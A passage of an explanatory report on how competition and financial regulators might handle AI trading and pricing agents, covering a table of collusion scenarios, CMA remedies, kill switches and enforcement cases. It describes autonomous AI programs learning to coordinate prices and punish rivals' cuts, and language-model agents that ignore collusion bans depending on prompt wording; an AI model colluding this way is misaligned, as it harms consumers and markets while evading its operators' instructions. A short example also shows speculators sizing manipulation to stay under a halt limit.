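| Classic collusion | Rivals agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Illegal |
| Hub and spoke | Rivals exchange sensitive information through a shared algorithm or data hub | Can be illegal without direct contact |
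| Predictable agent | Each firm's software follows rivals' price rises and punishes their cuts | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice |
| Autonomous AI | Programs told to maximise profit learn to coordinate | No separate test given |

The hypothetical program belongs in the last row. The CMA could address it through a market investigation, in which it can remedy coordination without proving that firms had any common understanding. It could, for example, restrict how firms' programs respond to rivals. But these remedies change how a market works in future and do not punish firms for past conduct.

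The FCA may also rely on existing powers. According to The Legal 500, the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in October 2026 that the regulator was not asking for new powers over AI. He listed the Enterprise Act 2002, the law behind market investigations, among the existing powers it would use.

Some of the CMA's other tools work only if a person knows about the collusion. The CMA offers up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and leniency for firms that confess, including those that exchanged sensitive information through a shared algorithm. Neither would help with the hypothetical firm, where nobody has anything to report. The CMA is also screening markets for algorithmic collusion, and this screening doesn't depend on informants.

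The CMA advises firms that use language models to try different wordings of their instructions and consider explicitly prohibiting collusion. Keppo and colleagues' GPT-5-mini agents responded to such instructions. But small changes in wording had unexpected effects on Fish and colleagues' agents, so a firm would also need to test the prohibition.

All of this concerns collusion. The account does not deal with manipulation of financial markets or with herding.

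### Circuit breakers and kill switches

A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. In the United States, share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. A kill switch usually stops one firm or program from trading and cancels its orders.

In June 2026 Breeden raised the question of whether markets needed similar measures for AI, but she had not announced a plan, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. A news report carried by Euronext described measures that would "limit or stop trading market-wide" if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

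A trading pause addresses herding most directly. If many funds sell because their models have misread the same news story, a pause gives people time to correct the mistake and better-informed buyers time to arrive. If the models still produce sell signals when trading resumes, prices will keep falling. Investors who expect a pause may also rush to sell before it starts, for much the same reason that mutual fund investors redeem early when they expect others to.

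A switch that stopped only AI traders would be harder to design. An exchange would have to know which orders came from AI. Many of the programs it switched off might also be buying, so removing them during a crash could make the price fall further.

Breeden also described simulations that the Bank is running with the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank to find out which features of agents cause herding. That research could help prevent herding, whereas a pause only limits the damage.

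CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reports that Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, wants safeguards against collusion, manipulation and volatile trading strategies. Trading halts would not help with the collusion described here, because speculators who hold back make prices move less and so are less likely to trigger a halt.

Trading halts could interrupt some manipulation, depending on their design. In the earlier example, an asset worth 106 was priced at 100. Two speculators pushed the price to 108, momentum traders took it to 118, and it then fell back to 106. A rule that paused trading only when the price fell 7% below its starting level would not have applied, because the price never fell below 100. A rule that also covered rises would have paused trading at 107, before the momentum traders bought. But the speculators could try a smaller version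 of the plan that stayed within the limit.

In remarks published by the ECB (2026), the economist Tobias Adrian warns that circuit breakers and kill switches may work less well in private or fragmented markets. AI could bring fast automated trading to such markets, which may lack the safeguards of exchanges. Cryptocurrency markets have the same problem, because a halt on one exchange does not stop trading on the others. Some language models already trade cryptocurrency with real money.

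### Enforcement cases so far

No enforcement case up to November 2026 appears to have involved a strategy that an algorithm learned by itself. In the best-known cases, people devised the scheme. Coscia had software written to spoof. In the CMA's 2016 case, two poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to carry out the agreement.

In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The software learned from data, but the department's main claim was that competing landlords had shared confidential information through it, as in the hub-and-spoke scenario.

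In a 2023 complaint, the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that an Amazon algorithm raised prices on products where it predicted that other shops would raise theirs too. This part of the complaint relied on a ban on "unfair methods of competition", which does not require an agreement. But the commission alleged that Amazon had created the algorithm for this purpose, so the case does not test whether the ban covers a strategy that nobody chose.

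The lack of cases may mean that few firms use such learners. Hall's 2024 speech cites a Dutch regulator's survey in which trading firms mostly used simple statistical models. Detection is also difficult, as it was with the German petrol stations. Even if a competition authority obtained a firm's software and used the forced-undercut test to show that the software had learned to punish price cuts, the authority would still have to prove an agreement or concerted practice before fining anyone under Article 101.
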